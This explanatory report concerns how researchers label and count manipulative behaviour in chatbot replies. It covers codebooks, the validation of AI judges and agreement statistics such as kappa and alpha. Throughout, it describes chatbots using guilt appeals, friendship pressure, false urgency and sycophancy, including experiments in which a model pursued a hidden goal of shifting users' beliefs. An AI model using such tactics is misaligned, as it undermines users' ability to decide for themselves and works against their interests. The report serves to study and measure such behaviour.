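# Inter-rater reliability and the validation of classifiers that label manipulative behaviour in AI responses

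## What is being measured, and the terms needed

Claims about how often AI systems manipulate people usually give the percentage of a chatbot's responses or conversations that contain a manipulative tactic. Getting this figure requires labelling each message as manipulative or not. Several people often share this work, and a computer program often does most of it. Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which different people label the same messages alike. Classifier validation tests whether a program's labels match the ones that careful people would give. The underlying problem is older than chatbots. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that social scientists have spent over fifty years measuring things like ideology and media bias, which nobody can observe directly and whose meaning people dispute.

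*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studies how companion apps, chatbots that their makers market as friends or partners, respond to farewells. For example, when a user types that it is time to go, the chatbot may answer, "You're leaving already?" The paper counts this reply as a way of making users feel guilty for leaving.

The message could be called manipulative because it arrives just after the user says they are leaving, it treats leaving as premature, and many of these apps earn more from users who stay longer. But friends often say the same thing to each other, nothing in it is false, and the user can close the app. Someone who had asked the chatbot to play a clingy character might be delighted by it. Reasonable people could disagree, but a study has to label the message as manipulative or not. That decision is divided among the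 people who define manipulation, the people who apply the definition to the message, and the people who build the program that will apply it to thousands more.

### Dark patterns, from web pages to chatbots

Most of the vocabulary for such tactics comes from web design. In *Dark Patterns*, Brignull (2010) proposed that name for designs carefully built to trick users into doing things they would not otherwise have done. His everyday examples included low-cost airlines that added insurance to a customer's basket unasked and mailing systems that demanded a long-forgotten password before letting anyone unsubscribe. He left out outright scams because he wanted techniques that respectable companies used. According to *Dr Harry Brignull*, a profile on Deceptive Patterns, the website he founded in 2010, lawmakers have since used concepts from his catalogue in laws including the EU's Digital Services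 Act and the California Privacy Rights Act.

The boundary between honest and deceptive design was unclear from the start. In *Dark Patterns*, a later article in A List Apart, Brignull placed designs on a continuum from honest to deceptive, using free trials that roll over into paid subscriptions as examples. Apple's MobileMe explained the rollover at sign-up and sent a reminder a week before charging. A credit-rating service hid it in wording that skimming readers would misunderstand. A DVD rental company fell between the two because it explained the terms clearly but sent no reminder. Brignull asked whether the missing email made that design less honest and conceded that the question was hard. "You're leaving already?" is similarly hard to classify.

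Later definitions cover more than web pages. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) includes any software that covertly or overtly makes people do things they would not otherwise do, and distinguishes patterns that deceive from patterns that manipulate. That distinction matters for chatbots because a guilt appeal when a user says goodbye can work without any false statement. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a set of test prompts for chatbots, adapts several patterns to conversation. Its patterns include brand bias (promoting the developer's own products), user retention (fostering a sense of friendship, for instance through ingratiating talk or by answering as if the chatbot were human) and sycophancy (being dishonest, even slightly, to reinforce what the user already believes).

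In this report, a dark pattern is a design or conversational tactic that steers users against their own interests or intentions, and a manipulative response is one that contains such a tactic. Dark patterns are harder to count in chatbots. An investigator can photograph a pre-ticked insurance box on a page, but a chatbot may write a guilt appeal only once, for one user, in a sentence that makes sense only in light of the preceding ones. Researchers therefore have to collect and label responses, because inspecting the design is not enough.

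### The chain from a message to a percentage

Suppose a consumer agency wants to know how often a companion app tries to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye. The agency must first define the population, which is the complete set of responses its claim will cover, such as every response the app gave to a farewell in March. Prevalence is the true share of that population that shows the behaviour. The agency wants to know this number but can only estimate it.

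Wallach and colleagues stress that the choice of population matters a great deal. Typical use and adversarial use, in which someone tries to provoke bad behaviour, yield different populations, and a percentage measured in one is a poor guide to the other. Kran and colleagues wrote their prompts to bring out each dark pattern, which is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but the resulting rates measure how often chatbots produce these patterns when provoked.

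Survey researchers call it coverage error when the population a study can reach differs from the one it is about. The agency would face this error if the company refused to hand over its logs and the agency's staff wrote the farewells themselves. Replaying messages that real users sent to another chatbot would not fully solve the problem because, as Wallach and colleagues observe, what users type depends on the system's previous response.

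Instead of reading every response from March, the agency draws a sample. The share in a random sample will differ somewhat from the true share by chance. A larger sample reduces this sampling error, but not bias in how the responses are selected. If the agency finds farewells by searching for the word "goodbye", it misses everyone who types "gtg" and includes people discussing a film with "goodbye" in its title. *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019), a catalogue of errors in research on online behaviour, gives a similar example in which a search for "Trump" also returns people talking about playing a trump card. It also warns that sampling posts over-represents the people who post most. Sampling chatbot responses would over-represent heavy users for the same reason.

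The agency also has to choose the item, the unit that receives a label. An item can be one response, one exchange (the farewell and the response to it) or a whole conversation. The choice affects how much context the labeller sees. Without the preceding message, a labeller can't tell whether "You're leaving already?" is a reply to a farewell or to someone who has just quit a job. The choice also affects the percentage reported. If the sample is one conversation with twenty responses, one of them manipulative, then 5% of the responses are manipulative but 100% of the conversations contain manipulation. A study that mixes up these units can report a badly wrong percentage even if every label is correct.

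The next step is to write the codebook, which contains the definitions, decision rules and examples used to decide what counts. Wallach and colleagues separate this into two jobs. The first is to narrow a broad idea, such as manipulation, to an explicit definition based on what people can observe. The second is to turn that definition into instructions, with examples and counterexamples. They complain that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the broad idea to a labelling tool, which makes it hard to know what the tool measures. Separating the jobs also makes disputes easier to settle. Someone who thinks a wistful goodbye is harmless disagrees with the definition. Someone who accepts the definition but can't tell whether it covers teasing has found a fault in the instructions. The error introduced at this step is one of definition, since a codebook can be so broad that it includes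 ordinary courtesy or so narrow that it misses anything subtler than begging.

A rater is a person or program that assigns a label to an item. Human raters get tired, misread sarcasm and fill gaps in the codebook from their own experience. Mistakes that everyone on the team makes are harder to notice than scattered ones that another rater would not repeat.

Human labelling is slow and expensive, so the agency would probably have people label a few hundred items and leave the rest to a classifier, which is any program that labels items automatically. A classifier could be as simple as a list of suspicious phrases. Many recent studies use an AI judge, a language model that receives the codebook and the item in a prompt and returns a label. Kran and colleagues had three language models from three companies label each of 9,240 conversations, which produced 27,720 labels. A classifier can flag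 a harmless item (a false positive) or miss a manipulative one (a false negative). Sen and colleagues advise particular care with tools designed for another context. For example, a program designed to detect pushy sales talk may miss sulking.

The agency now divides the number of flagged items by the total number of items to get the apparent prevalence. It can still make errors in choosing which items to count. It must decide whether someone who said goodbye thirty times in March should count thirty times, and whether to drop the items its raters found hardest, which may be the subtle ones.

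Finally, someone summarises the result in a sentence that other people will quote. "Our classifier flagged 17% of the farewell responses we sampled from this app in March" becomes "the app manipulates users 17% of the time", and a headline may extend that to companion apps in general. Each shortening drops a condition that the number depends on. VentureBeat's report on DarkBench described the manipulative behaviours the researchers found without telling readers that the prompts were designed to elicit them. It also called one model the least sycophantic, although that model did worse on sycophancy than most of the others in the researchers' own table.

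Of these errors, only sampling error disappears with enough data. An agency that labelled a million responses with a faulty codebook would get a very precise but wrong estimate.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which independent raters, or repeated ratings, give the same labels. The usual evidence for it is inter-annotator agreement. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) describes this as the extent to which several annotators apply the same labels to the same items. Validity is the degree to which the labels capture the behaviour they are named after. People often treat reliability as if it were validity, but raters can agree completely on labels that don't capture that behaviour at all.

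Suppose the agency's codebook has one rule, that a response to a farewell is manipulative if it contains a question. Three raters independently label the same 200 responses. Applying the rule requires no judgement, so they agree on every response.

The raters all label "You're leaving already?" as manipulative, which many people would accept. They also give that label to "Shall I save our chat before you go?", which is a courtesy, and they clear "Fine. I'll sit here alone in the dark, as usual", which is a plain guilt appeal with no question in it. Every rater makes the same errors on the last two items, so adding more raters who judge the same way would only produce more agreement without correcting those errors.

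Raters can agree on wrong labels even when the codebook is good. For example, three raters who all enjoy companion apps might read guilt appeals as charming and agree that they aren't manipulative. Similarly, a filter that searches for question marks returns identical labels every time it runs, even though a question mark doesn't show whether a response is manipulative.

Reliability still matters because labels cannot be valid without it. If two raters give the same item opposite labels, at least one of them is wrong. If this happens often, either some raters have misunderstood the codebook or the codebook does not fit the material. Low agreement is therefore strong evidence of a problem, while high agreement rules out some problems but does not establish that the labels are valid.

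### Testing a classifier against reference labels

To test a classifier, researchers need something to compare it with. They use reference labels, the labels they have decided to treat as correct, which usually come from several human raters. The items that both the humans and the classifier have labelled form the validation sample. Suppose the agency's validation sample holds 500 farewell responses. These counts are invented:

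| | Reference label: manipulative | Reference label: not manipulative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags the item | 40 | 45 | 85 |
| Classifier does not flag it | 10 | 405 | 415 |
| Total | 50 | 450 | 500 |

Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers usually call recall, is the share of true cases that the classifier flags. The first column holds 50 manipulative items, and the classifier flagged 40 of them, so its sensitivity is 40/50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the classifier leaves unflagged. The second column holds 450 non-manipulative items, and the classifier left 405 of them unflagged, so its specificity is 405/450, or 90%.

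Both figures are calculated down the columns, so they give the share of manipulative or harmless items that the classifier labels correctly. A reader who sees a flagged message needs to know how likely the flag is to be right, which is calculated along the top row. Of 85 flags, 40 are correct, or about 47%. This share is called precision or positive predictive value. A classifier can therefore catch four in five manipulative responses, clear nine in ten harmless ones, and still be wrong in more than half of its flags. This happens here because harmless items outnumber manipulative ones nine to one, so the tenth of harmless items wrongly flagged (45) is more than the four fifths of manipulative items correctly flagged (40).

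The share of items a classifier flags is called the apparent prevalence, because it can differ from the share that is positive under the reference labels. Here the classifier flagged 85 of 500 items (17%), while 50 (10%) were positive under the reference labels.

All of these figures treat the reference labels as correct. Wallach and colleagues argue that testing against a labelled dataset is not enough validation, because it covers only a single, very narrow sense of validity. For example, if the agency used the unanimous labels from the three raters with the rule about questions as its reference, a program that searched for question marks would score 100% on sensitivity, specificity and the share of correct flags.

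## Turning "manipulative" into labels that people can apply

Some features of a chatbot's reply are easy to label because they are visible in the words. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how chatbots refuse requests, had two people independently label 100 replies, and they agreed every time about whether the reply had complied. Judging what a reply does to an argument is harder. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when users disagree with them, had two experts label what became of the disputed claim. Their agreement, measured by κ (kappa), was only 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. An AI judge agreed with the human labels about equally well (0.52), so the distinction itself probably causes much of the difficulty.

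Manipulation is harder still, because its definitions refer to things that a transcript may not contain. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats manipulation as persuasion that deliberately gets round or weakens a person's capacity to reason. Rational persuasion, by contrast, offers facts and reasons and leaves the person to weigh them.

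"Deliberately" refers to intent, which a rater can't see in a response like "You're leaving already?" The company may have told the model to discourage people from leaving, or the model may have learned the phrase from ordinary human conversation, and the text would be the same either way. Raters can't see weakened reasoning either, because it happens in the user's head, and the same sentence may work on one person but not on another. Other definitions depend on harm. Akbulut and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. If a guilt appeal keeps someone up until three in the morning, the harm comes later that day, after the transcript has ended.

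Codebook writers therefore replace the definition with cues a rater can see, such as a guilt appeal or a false deadline. The DeepMind study measured both visible cues and their effects.

### Process and outcome

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm lies in the attempt, which disrespects a person's ability to decide for themselves even if it fails. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes what the person believes or does in a way that goes against their interests.

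The study comprised nine experiments with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100. They then either chatted with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns or turned over cards with one-sided information, and rated their view again. They also had a chance to act on their view, for example by donating part of a bonus. In both chat conditions, the model had a hidden goal of moving the participant in one direction. Under "explicit steering", it was also instructed to use manipulative cues. Under "non-explicit steering", it was given no such instruction and was told not to deceive.

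To measure process, an AI judge labelled every response in the public-policy chats for eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- othering and maligning, which means blaming or disparaging an out-group
- casting doubt on the user's environment, such as the news media
- casting doubt on the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of responses under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering.

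In public policy, both versions of the chatbot made people more likely to switch sides than the cards did. The odds of switching were 2.10 times as high with explicit steering and 1.83 times as high without it, but this difference was not statistically significant. Explicit steering produced more than three times as many responses containing a cue, with no detectable gain in persuasion. It did change more beliefs on some measures in finance and health, but the researchers did not count cues in those chats.

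Individual cues also differed in how they related to belief change. Participants changed their beliefs less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often in those where it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on the user's environment. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons. The model may have appealed to guilt when a participant was already resisting, which would make guilt look counterproductive even if it helped a little.

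A cue count can still measure process harm, which includes failed attempts at manipulation. It is a poor measure of influence, because a chatbot with more cues may change no more minds than one with fewer. A headline that a chatbot "manipulates users 30% of the time" suggests that the manipulation works, but the figure shows only that 30% of responses contained a cue. The study also does not show that the cues are harmless, because its outcome measure includes belief change from good arguments, which could easily hide a small effect of the cues.

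Even as a measure of process, the count depends on how each cue is worded. The study's definition of a guilt appeal covers making someone feel that they are acting badly by not doing something, whether or not the reproach is fair. A chatbot that reminds a user of his promise to drive his mother to hospital fits this definition, even though it hasn't bypassed his reasoning.

### How the DeepMind judge compared with people

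An appendix to the study describes how the researchers checked the judge. Two to five outside professors labelled one set of examples, which contained clear cases with and without each cue. The judge labelled 94.8% of these correctly and found 93.8% of the true cues.

The researchers also built a challenge set from up to 100 responses per cue that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, so it contained many borderline cases and no obvious negatives. Two people labelled these responses using the written definitions and examples. The updated judge matched the human labels only 57.3% of the time, and about 70% of its flags were correct by those labels.

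The judge's accuracy in the experiment that produced the 30.3% depends on how many of the real responses were borderline. Neither accuracy figure measures this directly, because the clear cases include no hard ones, and the challenge set omits easy cases and any cue that the earlier judge missed altogether.

Finally, experts labelled a small number of responses from the challenge set. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 again means chance, was 0.15 with the judge and −0.046 with the lay raters. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the judge has captured a more stable, if conservative, version of the cues. That is a generous reading, because 0.15 is close to chance and, with so few responses, the gap between the two figures could be noise. It seems safer to conclude that the written definitions did not lead experts, lay people and the judge to the same labels on borderline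 responses. If so, there was no settled answer to test the judge against. The researchers also say that the cues are partly open to interpretation and lack precise linguistic markers.

### Choices that a codebook has to make

A codebook can remove some of this ambiguity by settling several questions before labelling starts.

One decision is what unit to label. The DeepMind judge labelled single responses. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026), a paper on content moderation from Cisco, labels whole conversations, because harm can build up over turns that look innocent one at a time. Manipulation can build up in the same way, as when a chatbot mentions its loneliness every evening rather than once. But a label on a whole conversation doesn't show where the problem was. For *MentalManip* (2024), a dataset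 of dialogues, three annotators labelled each dialogue and could highlight the passages they found manipulative. Highlighting takes time, but it can show that two raters who both answered "yes" had different sentences in mind.

The codebook must also say how much context raters see. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) concerns users with suicidal thoughts who turned down a chatbot's suggestions of other help. The human coder saw the user's message, the reply, the phase of the conversation and the number of refusals so far, but not which chatbot had written the reply. Hiding the name keeps a company's reputation from influencing the labels. It is harder to decide whether raters should see the chatbot's hidden instructions. A rater who knows that the model was instructed to change the user's mind will probably label some sentences manipulative that they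 would otherwise have passed. A study of what users encounter should probably leave the instructions out, since users don't see them.

Raters can answer yes or no, or score severity. Scores keep more information, but raters use scales differently. For *CogManip* (2026), people and an AI judge scored 1,680 dialogues for manipulation. The judge's totals mostly fell between 20 and 40, while some people's ranged from 0 to 120. The researchers rescaled each rater's scores to the same average and spread, after which human and AI scores had a correlation of 0.459. They call this strong evidence of consistency and cite a very small p-value, but with 1,680 dialogues, that p-value shows only that the correlation is not zero. At 0.459, one set of scores accounts for about 21% of the variation in the other. Rescaling also removes information that a prevalence study needs, because a rater who saw manipulation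 nearly everywhere ends up with the same average as one who saw hardly any. A yes/no question requires the codebook to state the threshold for a yes, and raters can still mark an item as borderline.

One reply can contain several tactics. Berlin and Swanda gave annotators overlapping categories and found that the annotators often picked only one, even though several could apply. Asking a separate yes/no question for each tactic avoids this. Questions that combine two things also need to be split. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* had to split one field in two, because asking users what stands in the way of getting help is different from addressing an obstacle that the chatbot has assumed.

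Threshold words cause trouble whether they set the bar low or high. Kran and colleagues count "even slight dishonesty" in support of a user's beliefs as sycophancy, so a strict rater could flag "Good point!" after a mediocre one. The DeepMind definition of a fear appeal requires "excessive" negative emotion and a danger that the chatbot has exaggerated or invented. Suppose a chatbot arguing against live facial recognition says the technology has put innocent people in jail. The DeepMind study's own cards made the same claim and described the cases as documented. Raters can't tell whether the chatbot is exaggerating unless they know how often this happens. A rule could instead have raters judge whether the reply presents a possible harm as certain, which they can check in the text. Telling raters how cautious to be may not be enough. Berlin and Swanda gave each category a stated level of caution,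 and AI models given the same level still decided the same borderline cases differently.

A codebook needs a specific rule for role-play. Companion apps sell a persona, so exempting everything said in character would exempt the entire product, but disregarding the user's request would mean flagging a villain that the user had written. Berlin and Swanda use separate labels for what the user was trying to do and what appeared in the conversation. A manipulation codebook could adapt this by having raters record separately whether the tactic appears and whether the user asked for it. Readers could then calculate the percentage of manipulative responses with or without the requested cases.

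### Rewriting "fosters friendship"

Kran and colleagues ask whether a chatbot attempts to foster a sense of friendship, "especially in ways that misrepresent the chatbot's nature". The word "especially" leaves raters unsure whether misrepresentation is required or only makes the behaviour more serious. The word "attempt" means they must also judge intent. Ordinary friendliness could qualify too, although many users want it. Labels about relationships can be very hard to apply consistently. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, a human coder and the AI judge reached a κ of only 0.28 on whether a reply accepted the user's wish to talk only to the chatbot, and the researchers left that field out of their analysis.

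A more usable rule might tell raters to flag a response as "friendship pressure" if it meets both of these conditions:

- It claims or implies a personal bond with the user, or feelings or needs that concern the user, such as missing them.
- It presents that bond, feeling or need as a reason to stay, come back, spend money, reveal something personal or rely less on other people.

Two exclusions apply:

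- Raters do not flag warmth that asks for nothing, or a pleasantry in a reply that accepts the user's decision.
- They do not flag lines that the user asked a fictional character to say. Choosing a companion's personality in the settings does not count as asking, and the exclusion ends when the user steps out of the story.

Raters see the whole conversation up to the reply. If they can't decide, they leave the reply unflagged and mark it as borderline. The codebook would also include rulings on difficult cases, such as these invented ones:

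| Situation | Reply | Flag? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| User says goodnight | "I enjoyed this. Talk soon!" | No | A pleasantry that accepts the decision |
| User says goodnight | "I'll be counting the minutes until you're back." | Yes | Implies a need and makes it a reason to return, even as a joke |
| User describes a row with a friend | "I'd never treat you like that. You have me." | Yes | Uses the bond as a reason to rely less on the friend |
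| User asks for advice | "As your friend, I think you should call your sister." | No | Claims a bond but directs the user to someone else |
| User asks a pirate character to beg her to stay | "Leave, and I'll sink the ship!" | No | The user requested it |
| The same user types "ok, dinner, really going" | "Then you never loved me." | Yes | The user has left the story |
| User says goodbye | "You're leaving already?" | No | States no bond or need |

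Some people will object to the last ruling. De Freitas and his co-authors counted that reply as manipulative, so a codebook with this rule needs another label for replies that resist a farewell. The rule also misses a chatbot that is delightful for months and never asks for anything, which might keep people on an app more effectively than any guilt appeal.

### Evidence that rules change agreement

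In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated labelling tasks from 14 political science papers, giving people and language models the same codebooks. When they clarified an underspecified codebook, disagreement fell substantially among the people and among the more capable models.

*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) tested specific rules on a question close to manipulation. A user in each conversation pressed a chatbot to agree without offering new evidence. If the chatbot changed its position, three outside annotators judged whether it had done so for a reason (a "principled" revision) or had merely given in ("capitulation"). In a pilot on 30 conversations, κ for this judgement was 0.52, below the target of 0.7. Before labelling the full set, the researchers committed to three changes.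 Annotators had to quote the words that supported any "principled" label, had to choose "capitulation" when the basis was ambiguous, and could use a new in-between category. After these changes, κ rose to 0.74.

The new rules may not account for all of the improvement. The same annotators also judged whether the chatbot acknowledged the limits of its view and whether it pointed out a conflict between views. The three changes did not apply to those scales, but κ still rose from 0.71 to 0.78 on the first and from 0.68 to 0.81 on the second. Some of the improvement could come from practice, or from the use of a different sample of 60 conversations for the second measurement. But κ rose most on the revised scale, by 0.22, so the rules probably helped.

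For *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), three annotators discussed their disagreements, added an exclusion to one code and then reported a κ of 0.72 under the revised codebook. Because this figure came after the discussion, it can't show whether new annotators would read the exclusion the same way. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem. Agreement among its three human coders rose from 0.46 to 0.79 after adjudication, but the paper notes that the higher figure largely reflects the consistency of one person's rulings.

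The most detailed rules come from Berlin and Swanda. Their "constitution" for harassment is over 300 lines long and includes required elements, exclusions, worked examples and rulings on past disputes. They had six language models label real ChatGPT conversations, once with a paragraph-long definition and once with the constitution. Disagreement fell most between two models judging whether a user intended harassment, from 22.9 to 0.4 per 1,000 conversations, a 57-fold drop. Some other gains were small. For example, disagreement between two models over hateful content fell from 2.5 to 1.7 per 1,000.

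People applied the long document less consistently than the models did. On a separate set of 392 test conversations, three human annotators with the full constitution disagreed on non-violent crime at a rate of 301 per 1,000, compared with 84 per 1,000 for three language models. Three of four annotators did not flag a request for a pirated film, although the rules list piracy. The study did not test people with the short definition, so it can't show that the 300 lines helped them. If raters can't keep the rules in mind, validation compares the AI judge with their intuitions.

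### Whether tighter rules only narrow the concept

Rules like these may produce agreement by removing the difficult part of the concept. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge this danger in mechanical rules such as keyword counts, and the agency's rule about questions was an extreme case.

Narrowing a label can also reduce disagreement simply because raters flag fewer replies. Suppose two raters each flag 50 of 1,000 replies and disagree on 40. If a new rule leaves each of them with only 5 flags, they can disagree on at most 10 replies, so disagreement falls by at least three quarters even if they never flag the same reply. This may explain some of the 57-fold drop. Berlin and Swanda credit the improvement to explicit exclusions, such as fiction without a real target, and one of their samples had only 16 cases of harassment under the constitution.

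Their own history of the harassment rules supports the objection. The first version, which they call "precise but narrow", excluded political criticism of public figures and missed 65% of the test conversations that human annotators had called harassment. Of the 26 it missed, 17 were requests to invent defamatory claims about named politicians. All four annotators had labelled 23 of the 26 as harassment. A later version added specific rulings where models disagreed. The share of missed cases fell to 48%, and false alarms fell from 1.7% to 1.2%, which suggests that detailed rules can recover some cases that earlier rules excluded.

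The seriousness of that remaining 48% depends on whether one trusts the annotators. The paper treats many of their departures from the constitution as mistakes when it compares people with models, but treats their labels as correct when it measures missed cases. Either approach could be right for a given conversation. Someone still has to decide whether defaming a politician is harassment, because an agreement statistic can't be used to settle that question.

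Tighter rules can also widen a category. Counting ambiguous revisions as capitulation makes agreement easier, but it also puts every doubtful case in that category. Vishwarupe and colleagues found that 18.4% of one chatbot's revisions were principled and 49.1% were capitulation. They tell readers to treat the principled rate as an upper bound and the capitulation rate as a lower bound. But if the rule for ambiguous cases has any effect, it makes the principled rate too low and the capitulation rate too high.

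An agency can check for both problems. Before writing the rules, it could ask several people to pick out replies they would call manipulative in the everyday sense, and set those aside. It would then apply each new version of the codebook to those same replies, and someone would read the ones it didn't flag. The agency should also compare the percentage of replies flagged under the old and new rules, and read the ones that only the new rules flag. If "You're leaving already?" keeps turning up among the unflagged replies, the agency can add a label for resisting farewells, or report its figure as the rate of friendship pressure instead of the rate of manipulation.

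## Agreement statistics and how to calculate them

With a codebook written, the agency can check whether two people apply it alike. Suppose raters A and B work separately through the same 200 farewell responses and record whether each one contains a guilt appeal. These counts are invented:

| | B: yes | B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: yes | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A: no | 10 | 160 | 170 |
| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

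### Percent agreement and Cohen's κ

A and B both flagged 20 responses and both left 160 unflagged, so their percent agreement is (20 + 160)/200, or 0.90. Most of that agreement comes from the responses that neither flagged. They agreed on only half of the 40 responses that at least one of them flagged.

Two raters would agree on some responses even if they never read them. If A and B each chose "yes" at random 15% of the time, the rate at which both really used that label (30/200), they would both choose "yes" for 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 of the responses and both choose "no" for 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225. Chance agreement is the sum of these, 0.745, or about 149 of the 200 responses.

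Cohen (1960), in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales*, introduced κ to take this into account. It is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the raters achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A and B's observed agreement was 0.90, which is 0.90 − 0.745 = 0.155 above the agreement expected by chance. The most they could have exceeded chance by is 1 − 0.745 = 0.255, so κ = 0.155/0.255, or about 0.61. A negative κ would mean that they agreed less often than expected by chance.

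A study should still report the four counts, because many different tables give a κ of 0.61. κ also tends to be low when a behaviour is very rare or very common, so some researchers prefer a coefficient called AC1.

### An interval for κ

Another 200 responses from the same app would have given a somewhat different κ. A simple approximation to the standard error, which measures this variation, is:

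standard error = √[observed agreement × (1 − observed agreement) / number of items] / (1 − chance agreement)

For A and B, 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09, and 0.09/200 = 0.00045. The square root of that is 0.0212, and dividing by 0.255 gives a standard error of 0.083. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 0.16, either side of the estimate, so it runs from 0.44 to 0.77.

This shortcut treats chance agreement as a known number, although it is also estimated from the sample. A fuller formula that Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt published in 1969 accounts for this and gives an interval of 0.45 to 0.76, so the shortcut makes little difference here. Neither interval accounts for the choice of raters, so κ could fall outside both if the agency replaced A and B with two other people.

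Papers sometimes report a p-value to show that κ is above zero. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in their survey *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, point out that Cohen himself thought this trivial. People who have read the same instructions should agree more often than they would by chance. The agency needs to know how far they fall short of perfect agreement, and an interval from 0.44 to 0.77 for κ leaves that quite uncertain.

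### What counts as chance

The bag of slips is only one way to model chance agreement. In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) mention a 1988 comparison of 43 agreement measures for unordered categories.

The coefficient S, which dates from 1954, is calculated as if raters choosing at random would use every category equally often. With two categories, chance agreement is then 0.50, and S for A and B is (0.90 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.80. Suppose the agency adds an "unclear" option that neither rater ever picks. Chance agreement falls to 0.33 and S rises to 0.85, although no labels have changed. Artstein and Poesio give this as a reason to avoid S.

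Scott's π, from 1955, is closer to Cohen's κ. To calculate π, the researcher pools both raters' labels and uses the combined rate of "yes" for each rater, whereas κ uses each rater's own rate. A and B each said "yes" 15% of the time, so the two coefficients are identical here.

π and κ differ when one rater is stricter. Suppose A and B still disagree on 20 responses, but A flagged all 20 and B none, so A has flagged 40 responses in total and B 20. The pooled rate is still 15%, so π stays at 0.608. But chance agreement for κ becomes 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.74, so κ rises to 0.615, even though the raters disagree just as often and A now flags twice as many responses as B.

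Hayes and Krippendorff consider this a disqualifying fault, because a systematic difference between raters is itself unreliability. Artstein and Poesio, however, argue that agreement between two people with opposite leanings deserves more trust than agreement between two who lean the same way, and κ reflects that. But if the question is whether other people using a codebook would produce the same labels, they too recommend a coefficient with a pooled rate. The choice rarely matters much in practice, judging by the small difference between 0.608 and 0.615.

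### Fleiss' κ for several raters

Suppose a third rater, C, labels the same 200 responses. Each response now has three pairs of raters. All three pairs match if the raters all agree, but only one pair matches if they split two to one.

| Raters who said yes | Responses | Share of pairs that match |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 12 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 158 | 1 |

Observed agreement is the average of the last column over all 200 responses. The 176 unanimous responses contribute 176 and the 24 split ones contribute 8, so the average is 184/200, or 0.92. The three raters said "yes" 54 + 24 + 12 = 90 times out of 600, which is again 15%, so chance agreement is still 0.745. Fleiss' κ is (0.92 − 0.745)/0.255, or 0.69.

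Joseph Fleiss published Fleiss' kappa in 1971. The name is misleading because the coefficient estimates chance agreement from rates pooled across raters, as Scott's pi does, and not from each rater's separate rates, as Cohen's kappa does. Artstein and Poesio blame the name for years of confusion over which coefficient papers were reporting. The confusion has probably had little effect on the reported values, since the two estimates of chance agreement converge as raters are added. In one of their studies, which had 18 raters, the choice between them never changed a result beyond the third decimal place.

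Fleiss' κ suits a study in which every item receives the same number of labels. The raters can differ from item to item, because the calculation does not depend on who gave which label.

### Krippendorff's α for missing ratings and other scales

Real annotation projects are untidier. People leave halfway through, and a large sample may go out in overlapping batches so that no one reads everything. Krippendorff's α allows for this. Its general form uses disagreement:

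α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A and B disagreed on 20 of 200 responses, so observed disagreement is 0.10. Expected disagreement is the probability that two labels differ when drawn at random, without replacement, from all 400 of their labels. With 60 "yes" labels and 340 "no" labels, that probability is 2 × 60 × 340/(400 × 399), or 0.2556. So α = 1 − 0.10/0.2556, or 0.609. This is slightly higher than π, which is calculated as if the first label were put back before the second draw. The difference shrinks as the number of labels grows.

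*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) explains how to handle missing labels. The calculation pairs each label with every other label on the same response. A response with three labels yields three pairs, each of which counts half as much as the single pair from a response with two labels. This gives each response a weight equal to the number of labels it received. A response with only one label forms no pairs, so the calculation excludes it.

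This works well if the missing ratings are unrelated to the content of the responses. If raters skip the responses they find hardest, α will measure agreement on the easy ones, and weighting cannot correct the bias.

The same formula works for other kinds of scale once the researcher specifies how far apart any two labels are. All mismatches between plain categories count equally, while the distance between two numerical scores is their squared difference. Krippendorff illustrates this with four observers who rated 12 items from 1 to 5 and left 7 of the 48 ratings blank. α is 0.743 if the numbers are treated as unordered categories, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks, and 0.849 if they are treated as evenly spaced scores. Only the penalty for each mismatch differs between these calculations, so a study that reports α should also name the scale.

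Confidence intervals for α have no simple formula, so Hayes and Krippendorff use a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the data and recalculates α. In their example, five observers judged how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a political challenger, on a four-point scale from "sure loser" to "likely winner". The observers supplied 159 of the 200 possible ratings. The α for ranks was 0.76, with an interval from 0.71 to 0.81. Ignoring the order of the scale would have given 0.48, because most disagreements were only one step apart.

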